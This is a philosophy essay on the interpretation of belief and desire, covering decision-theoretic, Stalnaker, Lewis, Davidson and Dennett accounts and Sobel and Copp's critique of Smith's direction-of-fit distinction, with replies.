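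Ramsey's swapped bets don't settle which reading is right either. If we offer Nora ten lunches for a win or ten lunches for a loss, each bet is worth 5 on both readings, so she is indifferent and the test puts her degree of belief in a win at 0.5. But if she is the gloomy fan, her degree of belief is 0.25. The test goes wrong in that case because the result is not ethically neutral for her, and no choice between bets will show this because she cannot choose whether her team wins.

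Constant acts are also a problem because some are impossible. Savage needs an act that produces "celebrating my team's win" in every state, but this cannot happen in states where the team loses. Gaifman and Liu offer a way to avoid relying on such acts. This makes the framework more realistic, but an interpreter would still need a reason to compare utilities across states in one way rather than another.

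### Stalnaker's paired definitions

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker states the idea without numbers. He calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states" and defines each through the other. Someone desires that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if her beliefs were true. She believes that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if p and her other beliefs were true. Stanley quotes both passages in full in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*.

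These definitions allow for mistakes. If Nora puts the kettle on when the tea caddy is empty, she won't get any tea, but she would if her belief about the caddy were true, so she counts as wanting tea. Likewise, she counts as believing there is tea in the caddy because going to it would satisfy her desire if there were.

Each definition mentions the other state, so the two are circular as they stand. We could remove the circularity by applying them jointly, so that a set of beliefs and a set of desires are correct for Nora if the pair satisfies both definitions. But too many pairs do, as with the robot at the junction. For example, Nora may have put the kettle on because she wants steam for a blocked nose. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, argues that adding all her other dispositions doesn't help, because we can always adjust the desires to compensate for a change in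 the beliefs. Stalnaker agrees that so much indeterminacy is implausible and that a purely "pragmatic" theory of this kind is therefore false.

So Stalnaker adds a link between a belief and what normally causes it. A tree's rings indicate its age because a tree that grows normally has ten rings only if it is ten years old, and has them because it is that old. Stalnaker takes belief to be a kind of indication, so a person believes that p only if she is in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only because p is true, or because something that entails p is true. He describes this link as a "fixed point" from which to break into the circle. If nothing has ever given Nora the idea that steam clears the nose, that should count against the steam reading.

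The reference to optimal conditions allows for false beliefs. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in Nora, but shadows sometimes do. If the state's content were whatever causes it, she would believe that there is a dog or a shadow, and she would never be mistaken. Stalnaker looks only at what causes the state when everything is working well, so he can say that she believes there is a dog and is sometimes wrong.

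But the account then needs a definition of optimal conditions. Stanley cites Barry Loewer's requirement that a reduction of this kind specify them without appealing to meanings or other beliefs. Speaks notes that defining them as conditions in which a person's beliefs are true would be circular. Even excluding illusions risks circularity, since we naturally think of an illusion as an experience that misrepresents the world, and the account is supposed to explain representation. Good light, working eyes and a clear view are safer conditions to list, though it is not obvious that such a list could ever be complete.

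Speaks also argues that, with the causal tie, the account attributes too many beliefs to people. Suppose Tom sees a fire engine and is in the state that such a sight normally produces. Under optimal conditions, he would be in that state partly because a fire engine is in front of him and partly because his optic nerve is attached. The state therefore seems to indicate both facts, so the account seems to imply that Tom believes his optic nerve is attached, though he may never have thought about it. Stalnaker could treat the attached nerve as a background condition rather than something the state indicates, but then it is unclear how anyone could believe that their eyes are working properly.

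The tie between belief, desire and action may also fail to rule out rival assignments of beliefs and desires. Stalnaker knew that many states indicate things without being beliefs, and he relied on the connection with action to exclude them. His example was a bald head shiny enough to reflect its surroundings. Speaks replies with the case of a bald baseball player who runs towards the fence with his glove out. A state of the player's brain indicates that the ball will land near the fence, and a state of his scalp indicates that the ball is about to hit him on the head. We would say that he believes the ball will land near the fence and wants to catch it. But the definitions equally allow that he believes the ball will hit his head and wants to be hit while running towards the fence.

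The natural fix is to require that the indicating state also help cause the action, which the reflection on the scalp does not. Speaks then describes someone who believes only that it's hot, but whose skin temperature indicates that the air is exactly 97.6°F. Her warm skin helps cause her to look for air conditioning, so the revised account seems to imply that she believes the air is exactly 97.6°F.

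Stalnaker has a better answer to this than Speaks allows. Someone who believed it would give that figure if she wanted a prize for naming the temperature. This woman could only guess, so she lacks a disposition that the belief requires. But this answer works only if we can assume she would want the prize when we offered it. Stalnaker's tie restricts what people can believe, but he has no matching tie for desire, so an interpreter can still defend attributing a strange belief by also attributing a strange desire.

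Stalnaker's account also differs from Ramsey's and Savage's in that it depends on facts outside the person. *Stalnaker against internalism* explains that, on his view, two internally identical people may still have different beliefs if different objects in their surroundings caused their states. According to Stanley, Stalnaker identifies a belief's content with the possible situations in which it is true, so beliefs true in the same situations have the same content. All mathematical truths are true in every possible situation, so on this account there is only one to believe, and everybody believes it. Stalnaker tries to explain away such results, but Stanley is unconvinced.

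### Radical interpretation

David Lewis's proposal restricts desires as well as beliefs. In "Radical Interpretation", Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the masses and charges of his particles, his history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts alone.

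Lewis uses two main principles to connect the physical facts with Karl's attitudes. Under the rationalisation principle, we should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour rational. If his arm goes up, for example, raising it should have been a good thing to do according to those beliefs and desires. Under the principle of charity, we should attribute to him the beliefs and desires we would have in his place. Lewis supposes that Karl learns from evidence as we do and shares our basic values, so differences between his attitudes and ours should come from differences in what has happened to him.

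Rationalisation alone would barely constrain which beliefs and desires we could attribute to Karl. We could suppose that Karl most wants to make exactly the movements he makes, and then all his behaviour would be perfectly rational, whatever he believed. Charity excludes this, because people don't have basic values like that.

Charity also helps with the football ticket. If Nora has seen the same results as we have, and they would make us think a win is as likely as a loss, we should prefer the even-odds reading. If they would make us expect a defeat, the gloomy-fan reading looks better. This inference uses evidence about how she formed her beliefs, as well as her choices.

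In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis concedes that he stated the problem too individualistically. What a state is in Karl depends partly on what it normally does in creatures of his kind. This seems right, because if a brain state guides most people towards food but an injury makes it guide Karl away from food, we shouldn't automatically conclude that he wants to starve. According to *Stalnaker on Lewis on Intentionality*, Lewis also used causal constraints and a preference for natural contents, which group things by real similarities. We should therefore interpret Karl as believing that grass is green, not that it is "green until 2090 and blue afterwards", although both beliefs would lead to the same behaviour today.

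In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argues that an interpreter of an unknown language cannot start with detailed knowledge of what its speakers believe and intend, and so has to work out beliefs and meanings together. He compares this to decision theory, where we work out both beliefs and desires from preferences.

Suppose a speaker accepts the sentence "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby. The sentence could mean that it's raining, with the speaker usually right about the weather, or that the weather is dry, with the speaker nearly always wrong. The warehouse robot's inverted map raised the same problem. Davidson deals with it through a principle of charity, which holds that most of a speaker's beliefs are true in the interpreter's view.

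McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that we need such charity to ascribe beliefs. He argues that if interpretation had to make people mostly right, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which is absurd. This is unlikely to trouble Davidson much, because he willingly concluded that massive error is impossible. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use charity only to choose between interpretations, without also refuting scepticism. Lewis's version of charity seems less vulnerable, because he asks what we would believe in Karl's place, not what is true. If Karl had spent his life in a convincing simulation, we should interpret him as fooled, since we would have been fooled too.

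Daniel Dennett relies mainly on prediction. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. For example, a chess computer's opponent could in principle predict its moves from its circuits or program, but it is far easier to predict them by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make the best move it can find. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance.

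Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance toward a system first works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purposes. She then predicts that it will do what is rational in light of both. If her predictions succeed well enough, Dennett counts the system as having beliefs and desires, at least in the sense that interests him. When a jammed wheel makes a robot always turn left, supposing that the wheel wants something does not improve the predictions.

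Lewis, Davidson and Dennett all use overlapping constraints, but Lewis keeps adding them to exclude interpretations that seem plainly wrong, while Davidson and Dennett can accept that some interpretations will remain tied. For instance, we would predict the same ticket choices on the gloomy-fan and even-odds readings, so predicting those choices correctly could not favour either.

### Whether the constraints already use belief and desire

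A critic can object that these constraints are stated in terms of what a person would *believe* or *want*, so using them to explain belief and desire is circular. The strength of this objection depends on whether we can restate each constraint without those words.

The rationality constraint largely avoids the circularity objection. "The agent maximises expected utility" is a mathematical condition on a probability function, a utility function and some behaviour. We can check whether a pair of functions meets it without first deciding that one describes beliefs and the other desires. If an interpreter doesn't assume rationality, even more pairs will fit the behaviour, which matters when researchers infer an AI system's rewards from what it does.

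However, describing Nora's behaviour as a preference between bets already assumes something about her beliefs. Savage begins with preferences between acts, but we observe only her hand reaching for a piece of card. If she misread the ticket as paying out on a loss, she did not prefer the bet we thought we were offering her. To know which acts she was choosing between, we need to know what she believed about her options. Lewis avoids this assumption because his interpreter starts with only the physical facts and has to assign beliefs about the options along with everything else. But this means the other constraints have to determine more.

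Charity is harder to restate. If Karl must believe what *we* would believe, the interpreter's beliefs are part of the definition. If we instead solve for everyone at once, requiring only that people resemble one another is too weak. We would all still resemble one another if we gave every football fan, ourselves included, the gloomy-fan reading.

A better restatement would describe the shared way of learning and the shared basic values directly. The interpreter could specify a rule that takes a history of sensory stimulation and returns a probability function, and a list of outcomes, such as food and company, to which the utility function must give high values. The interpreter could state both without mentioning belief or desire. We would probably compile them by studying people whose beliefs and desires we thought we already knew, but that wouldn't make belief or desire part of their content.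 The drawback is that somebody has to supply the rule and the list, and they may be wrong for creatures unlike us.

Davidson's evidence already includes an attitude, since a speaker who holds a sentence true believes that it is true. Davidson allows this because an interpreter can often tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. This would make an analysis of belief in general circular, but Davidson is trying to show how evidence that omits the details of what someone believes can support conclusions about those details, not to reduce belief to something else.

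Dennett's test relies on an interpreter who ascribes beliefs, which is like defining a forged banknote as one that an experienced cashier would judge to be forged. The interpreter must also have beliefs of her own to do this. Dennett could replace her with a procedure that predicts the system's moves from a probability function and a utility function, and we could check its predictions without using the notion of belief. But it would then be unclear why we should call the probability function the system's beliefs. The obvious answer is that it changes with evidence and tends to match how things are, which is a claim about how the function relates to the world and not only about how well it predicts.

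Other philosophers think that an interpreter should also look at how the mind stores information. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) count Lewis, Davidson and Stalnaker among the dispositionalists about belief. They defend a rival view, on which believing something means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation. They suggest that someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127, should take longer to agree with the second claim because she has to infer it. She might bet on both claims with equal confidence, so her choices between bets would not show which one she had stored.

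They propose to identify the relation that makes a stored representation a belief by how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Such an account could in principle describe belief without mentioning desire. Whether it avoids the circle would depend on how it described acquisition. Saying that people acquire beliefs by perceiving that things are so would still be circular, because "perceiving that" already presupposes belief. Describing which stimuli produce and remove the stored representation might avoid the circle.

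## Sobel and Copp's argument against direction of fit, 2001

Michael Smith also identifies beliefs partly by what removes them. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he separates beliefs from desires by what happens to each when its holder has a perception that conflicts with it. He meant this as an exact version of the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers usually trace to a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

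In the story, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has butter on his list but buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record, and he can correct it by changing the word. The two lists could contain exactly the same words, but they differ in where the mistake lies when a list doesn't match what the man bought.

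In Anscombe's example, the shopping list expresses an intention if the man wrote it and an order if his wife did. Later philosophers compared the list to a desire and the detective's record to a belief. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that replacing intentions and orders with desires misreads Anscombe, though according to Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, philosophers still dispute whether she held a direction-of-fit theory. The substitution matters because a man who picks up margarine has made a mistake if he intended to buy butter, but may not have if he would merely have liked butter.

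Mark Platts gave the best-known version of the direction-of-fit distinction between belief and desire in 1979, without endorsing it. He wrote that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. Law (2007) points out in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that the second half is awkward because some desires ought not to be satisfied.

### Why Humeans wanted a sharp line

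David Hume claimed that a desire has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of anything else. Modern Humeans about motivation hold that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who learns that the building is on fire will run for the door, but only because she also wants to stay alive. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* explains that Humeans deny any necessary connection between beliefs and desires. They think that for any belief and any desire, a person could have one without the other, so no single state is both.

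Much of the interest in this claim comes from ethics. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still takes the central problem to be that three attractive claims seem inconsistent: morality is objective, moral judgements are necessarily connected with motivation in some way, and Hume was right about motivation. If the judgement that one ought to help a neighbour is a belief about an objective matter, and making it necessarily involves some motivation to help, then at least one belief seems to be necessarily connected with motivation, contrary to Hume's view.

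Direction of fit seemed to offer an argument for the Humean view. As Law sets it out, cognitive states such as beliefs have one direction of fit, motivational states have the other, and no state can have both, so no cognitive state is a motivational state. Critics usually attack the claim that no state can have both. To defend it, Humeans need a non-metaphorical definition of direction of fit.

Smith had a further reason to avoid Platts's "should". He wanted to use belief and desire to explain what normative judgements are, and that explanation would have been circular if his account of belief and desire had already relied on normative notions. So he looked for a difference in what the two states do.

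### Smith's account

According to Smith, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not p. A desire that p tends to endure in the same situation, and it disposes its holder to bring p about. He adds that this is a rough and partial account of the difference.

Suppose Nora believes there is milk in the fridge, and Tom wants there to be. They open the door and see an empty shelf. Nora loses her belief, but Tom still has his desire, so he goes to the shop.

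Frost points out that this account involves three tendencies. Beliefs tend to disappear in the face of a contrary perception, while desires tend both to survive it and to move their holders to act. Smith has not shown that a state couldn't move its holder to act while it lasted and also disappear when she perceived something contrary to it. Philosophers call states that are both belief-like and desire-like "besires". For example, a besire might be a moral judgement that led someone to go and help a neighbour, and that she dropped when she saw he was fine. So even if Smith's account classified ordinary beliefs and desires perfectly, Humeans would need a further argument to rule out besires. Sobel and Copp deny that it classifies even the ordinary cases correctly.

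### The argument in steps

Sobel and Copp call the state that we want to classify the *background state*, and the perception that is supposed to reveal its type the *introduced state*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Smith wants to explain what beliefs and desires consist in, so his explanation must not use either notion.
2. He classifies a background state with the content that p by whether it tends to survive an introduced state with the content that not p.
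3. He needs an introduced state because facts don't remove a belief until its holder takes them in.
4. If the introduced state is a belief that not p, or implies one, the account is circular.
5. If it only seems to the holder that not p, she can dismiss the appearance. Some beliefs will then survive it, and the account will fail to count them as beliefs.
6. If the introduced state can be any state with the content that not p, then some intentions and some desires will disappear in the way that only beliefs are supposed to.
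7. Nobody has found another state that is not a belief but affects a belief that p just as an incompatible belief would.
8. So direction of fit does not explain the difference between belief and desire.

Step 3 prevents Smith from saying that beliefs depend on the facts and desires don't. If someone finishes the milk while Nora is at work, her belief that there is milk in the fridge can last all day. It disappears when she opens the fridge, because only then does something in her mind represent the shelf as empty.

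This state cannot be the belief that there is no milk, or the account would be openly circular. It also can't be a perception *that* there is no milk, since perceiving that something is so implies believing it. So Smith writes "a perception with the content that not p". A person can have a perception with the content that the road is wet without believing that it is, if they take the perception to be an illusion. According to Frost, Smith confirmed in correspondence with Lloyd Humberstone that he meant how things appear to someone, whether or not they are that way. Sobel and Copp agree that this wording avoids circularity.

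A referee for their paper pointed out another kind of perception that does not imply the corresponding belief. Oedipus can see his mother enter the room without believing that his mother has entered, because he doesn't know who she is. But for the same reason, seeing her enter may not affect his belief that his mother is elsewhere. A perception can conflict with that belief only if it represents the woman *as* his mother.

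Smith's wording is a problem because people often dismiss appearances. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what looks like a puddle ahead. She has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but still believes it is dry. Her belief does not do what Smith says beliefs do. It doesn't fit his description of a desire either, because the apparent puddle does not make her want to dry the road. So his account seems to leave an ordinary belief unclassified.

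Smith could reply that he wrote "tends to", and that a tendency does not always take effect. Sobel and Copp consider the suggestion that the driver's belief must have at least some tendency to give way, because a functionalist would otherwise struggle to explain what gives the perception its content. They answer that an experienced driver has no such tendency.

Law develops the reply by comparing beliefs to sugar, which is soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Each belief might likewise have a tendency to disappear that something else can block. Law rejects this because of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A teacher who has just measured the lines still believes they are equal after adding the arrowheads, and Law sees no reason to say that this belief has any tendency to disappear.

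The sugar analogy seems better than Law allows. On a cool, rainy day, the same driver would stop believing that the road was dry as soon as she saw a puddle. We can reasonably say that her belief has the tendency on both days and that her knowledge of mirages blocks it on the hot one. But Smith then has to say what can block it. A chemist can describe saturated water by how much sugar it already contains, but the obvious description of the driver is that she believes the appearance is misleading, and belief is what Smith is trying to explain.

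### Two repairs

Sobel and Copp first consider repairing the account by requiring a perception that counts as evidence that not p. This deals with the puddle, because the driver doesn't treat the shimmer on the road as evidence of water. But the holder of the belief must treat the perception as evidence. A rash that any doctor would recognise as a sign of illness won't affect a patient's belief that he is healthy if he thinks nothing of it. And they argue that to treat something as evidence that not p is to believe that it counts in favour of believing that not p. The repaired account would then use the notion of belief twice, once for the holder's attitude and once in the content of that attitude.

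The other repair is to specify the introduced state only by its content, that not p. We would then check whether any kind of state with that content removes the background state. This repair fails when we include states other than beliefs and desires, though it looks promising for those two alone. The table applies it to Sobel and Copp's example of seeing Paris.

| Background state | Introduced state | Does the background state tend to disappear? |
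|---|---|---|
| Belief that one will see Paris | Belief that one will not | Yes |
| Belief that one will see Paris | Desire not to | No |
| Desire to see Paris | Belief that one will not | No |
| Desire to see Paris | Desire not to | Not necessarily, since people often have conflicting desires |
| Intention to visit Paris | Desire not to | Yes, to some extent |
| Desire to see Paris | Settled contentment with not having seen it | Yes, to some extent |

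An intention can also disappear, so we can't conclude from the first four rows that any state that tends to disappear is a belief. The case of contentment shows that a desire can disappear too, so the problem remains even if we only want to tell beliefs from desires.

The repair fails even if being content with not having seen Paris partly *consists* in no longer wanting to see it, so that contentment does not really remove the desire. To exclude contentment on this ground, Smith would have to require that the introduced state not involve the absence of a desire, and this requirement uses the notion of desire.

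Assuming and fantasising also cause trouble for the direction-of-fit account. Archer notes that philosophers often give them the same direction of fit as belief, although a person doesn't have to give up an assumption because it is false. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the road is dry can keep assuming it even when she sees that it is wet.

### Beliefs that survive and desires that don't

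Sobel and Copp also describe two people with stubborn beliefs. Fred sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he is still sure that it will not rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she grants that the amount of evil in the world makes it look otherwise. Sobel and Copp ask whether we must say that Fred and Nicole merely wish these things were true. Frost has a similar example of someone who believes in a friend's innocence and whose first impulse, when things look bad for the friend, is to look for reasons to doubt the appearances.

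These cases are less convincing than the puddle case. Fred's belief may well have some tendency to go away in response to the clouds, but his other reasons for expecting a dry day outweigh that tendency. And if the person whose friend is accused looks for reasons to doubt the appearances, the appearances are presumably putting some pressure on her belief.

Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is a harder case for Smith, because Jim won't let any appearance shake it. If he put two coins in an empty box, then two more, and counted five, he would conclude that he had miscounted or that someone was playing a trick on him. The driver would give up her belief on a rainy day, but it is hard to think of when Jim would give up his. Smith could limit his account to beliefs about things we can perceive. But as Law argues, if some beliefs lack the tendency to give way to contrary appearances, something else must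 make them beliefs, so that tendency no longer defines belief.

Desires can also disappear when Smith's account implies that they should last. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but she switches teams depending on recent results. When she sees the 49ers losing, she tends to stop wanting them to win. Sobel and Copp argue that her desire for a 49ers victory is real while it lasts. Even if her underlying desire is to support whichever team is winning, she can satisfy it only by wanting some particular team to win.

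Frost adds that even someone who is not fickle tends to stop wanting a car to be red *now* when he sees that it is blue. He may start to want it to be red soon, but that is a different desire.

Law cites Amartya Sen's report that Indian women typically rated their own health higher than men did, although they were no healthier. Sen suggested that the women were content with relatively poor health because they knew they had less access to health care. Law concludes that their desire for good care had disappeared. People do sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, but the ratings don't establish that these women did, since a woman could be content with her health and still want better care.

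Smith had suggested in a note that betting reveals some problematic desires. Someone who wants p should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery that offers p as the prize. A referee suggested that this might also help with Sue, whose willingness to bet could show that she had the desire even though it didn't last. Sobel and Copp answer that no lottery could offer what Sue wants. She wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a competitive game, and a lottery that awarded them the win would not give her that. In other cases, people want things they think nobody can award.

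Even when a suitable lottery exists, buying a ticket is a sign of wanting the prize only if the buyer believes the ticket might win it. Smith therefore can't add the lottery test to his definition of desire without mentioning belief.

### Does trusting a perception require a belief?

Sobel and Copp's dilemma works only if there is no suitable state between a belief that not p and a mere appearance that not p. A perception that its holder *trusts* seems to be such a state, since trusted perceptions do tend to remove beliefs that conflict with them. Sobel and Copp say that a perception will do this only if the holder thinks it is accurate. If thinking so is always a further belief, then appealing to trusted perceptions makes Smith's account circular. The requirement of a further belief is the weakest step in their argument, because Nora doesn't seem to need an opinion about her eyesight before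 seeing the empty shelf can change her mind about the milk.

Animals also make the step look doubtful. Smith now counts infants, kangaroos, magpies, sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, because he thinks innate drives linked to perception and movement are presumably the most primitive form of desire and belief. A magpie that returns to its hidden food and finds it gone presumably stops believing the food is there. It is much less plausible that the magpie also has a belief about whether its perception is accurate. If magpies have beliefs at all, trusting a perception may be no more than not distrusting it.

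A regress argument supports the same conclusion. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates* discusses Ryle's argument that acting intelligently cannot always require first thinking about a proposition. That thinking can itself be intelligent or stupid, so it would require earlier intelligent thinking, and nobody could ever begin. Similarly, if a perception could change Nora's mind only with the help of a belief that it was accurate, we could ask what she needed in order to apply *that* belief. At some point, one state must affect another without the help of a further belief.

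But this doesn't show that the perception is the state that has its effect without help. Carl Ginet replied to Ryle that a person can act directly on what she knows without contemplating it. A defender of Sobel and Copp could likewise say that Nora has always believed that her eyes are reliable, and that this belief affects her without her noticing. That seems possible for Nora, but it is strange to say that a magpie believes its eyes are reliable.

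Smith could instead treat trust as a default that doesn't require a belief, and say that a belief that p tends to disappear given a perception with the content that not p, *unless the holder distrusts the perception*. This gives the right result for both Nora and the driver. But the driver distrusts the apparent puddle because she believes that hot roads often look wet, so the account still seems to need belief to describe the exception, though not the normal case. Law thinks people ought to give up a belief only when the contrary perception is accurate or they have no independent reason to doubt it. Adding the second condition to the account would raise the same question, because people's reasons to doubt a perception usually depend on something else they believe.

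Smith could state the exception with a variable, as in a Ramsey sentence. A belief would then be a state that contrary perceptions tend to remove unless *some* other state prevents its removal. This avoids the word "belief", but desires could then count as beliefs. Tom's desire for milk survives the sight of the empty shelf, and we could say that the sight tends to remove the desire but his thirst prevents this.

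To exclude this, Smith might require the preventing state to have content that casts doubt on the perception, such as that hot roads often look wet. But someone could *want* hot roads to look wet, perhaps for a photograph, and this desire would give her no reason to dismiss the puddle. So the preventing state has to be a belief or something very like one.

So if Sobel and Copp mean that every trusted perception needs the support of a further belief, they are probably wrong. But Smith still has to distinguish beliefs from desires to say when people distrust their perceptions. He might be able to do this by defining all the states together, as Lewis does, but then whether a state is a belief would depend on much more than its response to a contrary perception. And trust doesn't explain why Sue stops supporting the 49ers, because she has no doubt that they are losing.

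### The accounts they do not rule out

Sobel and Copp say they have not argued against all functionalist accounts of belief and desire. They agree that different norms apply to beliefs and desires, but deny that this is what makes a state a belief or a desire. They conclude that the more fundamental difference is descriptive. They expect a plausible functionalism to give beliefs and desires a variety of roles, including different roles in inference and in changing a person's overall state of mind, and they note that Smith acknowledges such further roles. They think direction of fit may be only a metaphor that gives an intuitive sense of how beliefs and desires differ.

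The warehouse robot shows why a single role might not be enough. Two engineers disagreed about the flag that goes up when the battery is low. One thought it gave the robot the goal of reaching the charger, and her colleague thought it represented the battery as low. Smith's test looks like a good way to settle this if we use the robot's sensor readings in place of perceptions.

The colleague takes p to be "the battery is low". When she charges the battery, the sensor reading shows that it is not low, and the flag goes down, as a belief should. The first engineer takes p to be "the robot is at the charger". The camera shows that the robot is somewhere else, but the flag stays up and helps steer the robot left, as a desire should. Each engineer gets the result she expected because she has to choose a content for the flag before running the test, and that content is part of what they disagree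 about.

The flag's role in inference might help decide between the two engineers. If the robot also used the flag to calculate how long it could run before shutting down, that would support the colleague. If the flag made the robot compare routes by whether they ended at the charger, and take a new one when the usual aisle was blocked, that would support the first engineer. The robot as described does neither, so there may be no fact about which engineer is right.

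## Replies to Sobel and Copp

The puzzle about the robot's flag suggests that no single test separates beliefs from desires, and Michael Smith may not have meant to rely on one. Frost reports that Smith, in the notes to *The Moral Problem*, recommends replacing talk of direction of fit, which he often finds too loose, with direct talk about patterns of dispositions. When Smith does use the phrase, he means it as shorthand for "whole packages of dispositions constitutive of desiring and believing".

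### Packages of dispositions

Defining each state by a package of dispositions, rather than a single one, handles the awkward cases better. Jim would go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4 however things appeared to him, but he still uses the belief to check his change. Sue stops wanting the 49ers to win once they are losing, but until then she cheers them on and groans at their mistakes. If a state can be a belief or a desire without having every disposition in its package, neither case is a counterexample. Sobel and Copp would have little reason to object, since they expect a successful functionalism to give each state several roles.

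This doesn't yet remove the threat of circularity. Jim checks his change because he wants the right amount, and Sue cheers because she believes there is a match on. Smith would have to define the whole package at once, as Lewis does, with variables in place of "belief" and "desire". He could then define the driver's knowledge of mirages along with the other states, instead of having to describe it beforehand. This seems to be the best descriptive reply to Sobel and Copp, though it works only if the package contains enough detail to distinguish beliefs from desires.

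Frost objects that a theory of packages of dispositions is no longer a theory of direction of fit. The phrase "direction of fit" suggests exactly two relations between mind and world, each the reverse of the other, which would explain why there are just two basic kinds of state. But dispositions can combine in any number of ways, and a package could be partly belief-like and partly desire-like. So Smith can use packages to defend functionalism, but he loses the quick argument that no state is both a belief and a desire.

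### A signal below the level of belief

Smith might instead deny that the introduced state must be either a belief or an appearance its holder can dismiss. When Nora opens the fridge, cells in her eyes and brain respond to light from the empty shelf before she has any opinion about the milk. She can't distrust these signals, because she isn't aware of them. Smith could say that a belief is a state that such signals tend to remove, and a neuroscientist could describe the signals without mentioning belief.

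This avoids the circle, but the apparent puddle is still a problem. The shimmer on a hot road presumably produces much the same early signals as water would, yet the driver still believes that the road is dry. Smith could look for a later signal that reaches the driver's stored beliefs only after her brain has allowed for mirages. There would be no such signal on the hot day, which is the right result. But he would need a way to identify the signal without circularity, and both "the signal that updates beliefs" and "the signal that occurs once she has judged the appearance to be genuine" are circular.

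An engineer has an easier job with the robot, since she can point to the wire that carries new values to memory cell 14. Neuroscientists may one day find something similar in magpies. That would cast doubt on Sobel and Copp's claim that only a belief can play the role of the introduced state, but it would not be enough to define belief. This is because the battery sensor resets the robot's flag in much the same way as the camera resets the cell, and the engineers disagree about whether the flag is a representation or a goal.

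### Making the difference normative

Norms can apply to a belief before its holder learns the facts. Once the milk is gone, Nora's belief that there is some in the fridge is mistaken, and in one sense she ought not to hold it, even if she is at work and can't know. So an account of what *ought* to happen to beliefs and desires might not need an introduced state.

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) wanted to explain where this "ought" comes from, and he looked for it in people's intentions about their own attitudes. Frost gives his two formulas:

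Belief: Intend (¬Bp / ¬p)

Desire: Intend (p / Wp)

B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that". Someone who believes that p intends not to believe it, given that it is false, and someone who wants p intends p to come about, given that she wants it.

One difficulty is that people don't intend to satisfy all their desires. A man who is horrified to find himself wanting to push a stranger off a railway platform has no intention of doing so. Humberstone admits that "intend" is too strong, but Frost complains that he doesn't supply a better word. The more serious objection is that the account is circular. Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires, so Humberstone uses a desire-like state to explain what beliefs and desires are. He knew about this problem and offered a partial defence. His account also seems too demanding for animals, since a magpie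 would need an intention about its own beliefs before it could believe that its food was under a stone.

Frost considers replacing the intention with a bare standard, on which it is incorrect to believe that p when p is false, whatever anyone intends. Other normative accounts also do without higher-order intentions.

Nick Zangwill (1998) distinguishes belief from desire by appealing to what makes attitudes rational. In the version Sobel and Copp quote, a state with the content that p is a belief only if the perceptual experience that p would make that state rational. The state is a desire only if having it would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring p about. Seeing the empty shelf makes it rational for Nora to believe that the milk is gone. Tom's desire for milk makes it rational for him to intend to get some.

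Sobel and Copp reply that Zangwill has brought the introduced state back. If having the perceptual experience that p involves believing that p, his account is circular. If it involves only an appearance, then on a hot day the driver's experience of a puddle should make it rational for her to believe that the road is wet, but it doesn't. This objection seems right. Zangwill's other condition may also be a problem, because it mentions intention, which is hard to explain without belief or desire.

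The objection does not affect accounts that connect beliefs directly with facts. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that we have reason to revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but reason to change the world when a desire is unsatisfied. Paar, in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes a more exact definition of desire from Gregory. A mental state with the content that p is a desire that p if, when p is not the case, the state gives its holder a subjective reason to make p the case. Tom's state gives him such a reason when there is no milk, while Nora's belief that there is milk gives her no reason to buy any.

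Sobel and Copp argue that any norm connecting beliefs with facts presupposes the difference between truth, which beliefs can have, and satisfaction, which is all that desires can have. Direction of fit was supposed to explain that difference. But the norm doesn't need to mention truth or satisfaction, as in "If there is no milk in the fridge, Nora ought to give up this state." This does assume that the state is about milk, but so did Smith's account.

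Their other, more serious objection is that a state is subject to the norms for belief *because* it is a belief, so those norms can't be what makes it one. They compare this to murder, which is wrong because of non-moral facts about the killings that count as murder. Likewise, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, some non-normative difference between them must explain why.

Chess suggests a way to resist this. A bottle top can stand in for a lost bishop, and it is a bishop because the players have agreed that it may move only diagonally. It would be odd to say that the rule applies because the bottle top was already a bishop in some more basic sense. But the players' agreement is a non-normative fact, and nobody has agreed to treat a state of Nora's brain as a belief, so something else must make the norms apply to it. The obvious candidates are how perception produces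 the state and how the state guides her actions, which are the roles a descriptive account would use. Gregory claims to answer two of Sobel and Copp's objections, but a normative account that answered this one would probably also need a descriptive account.

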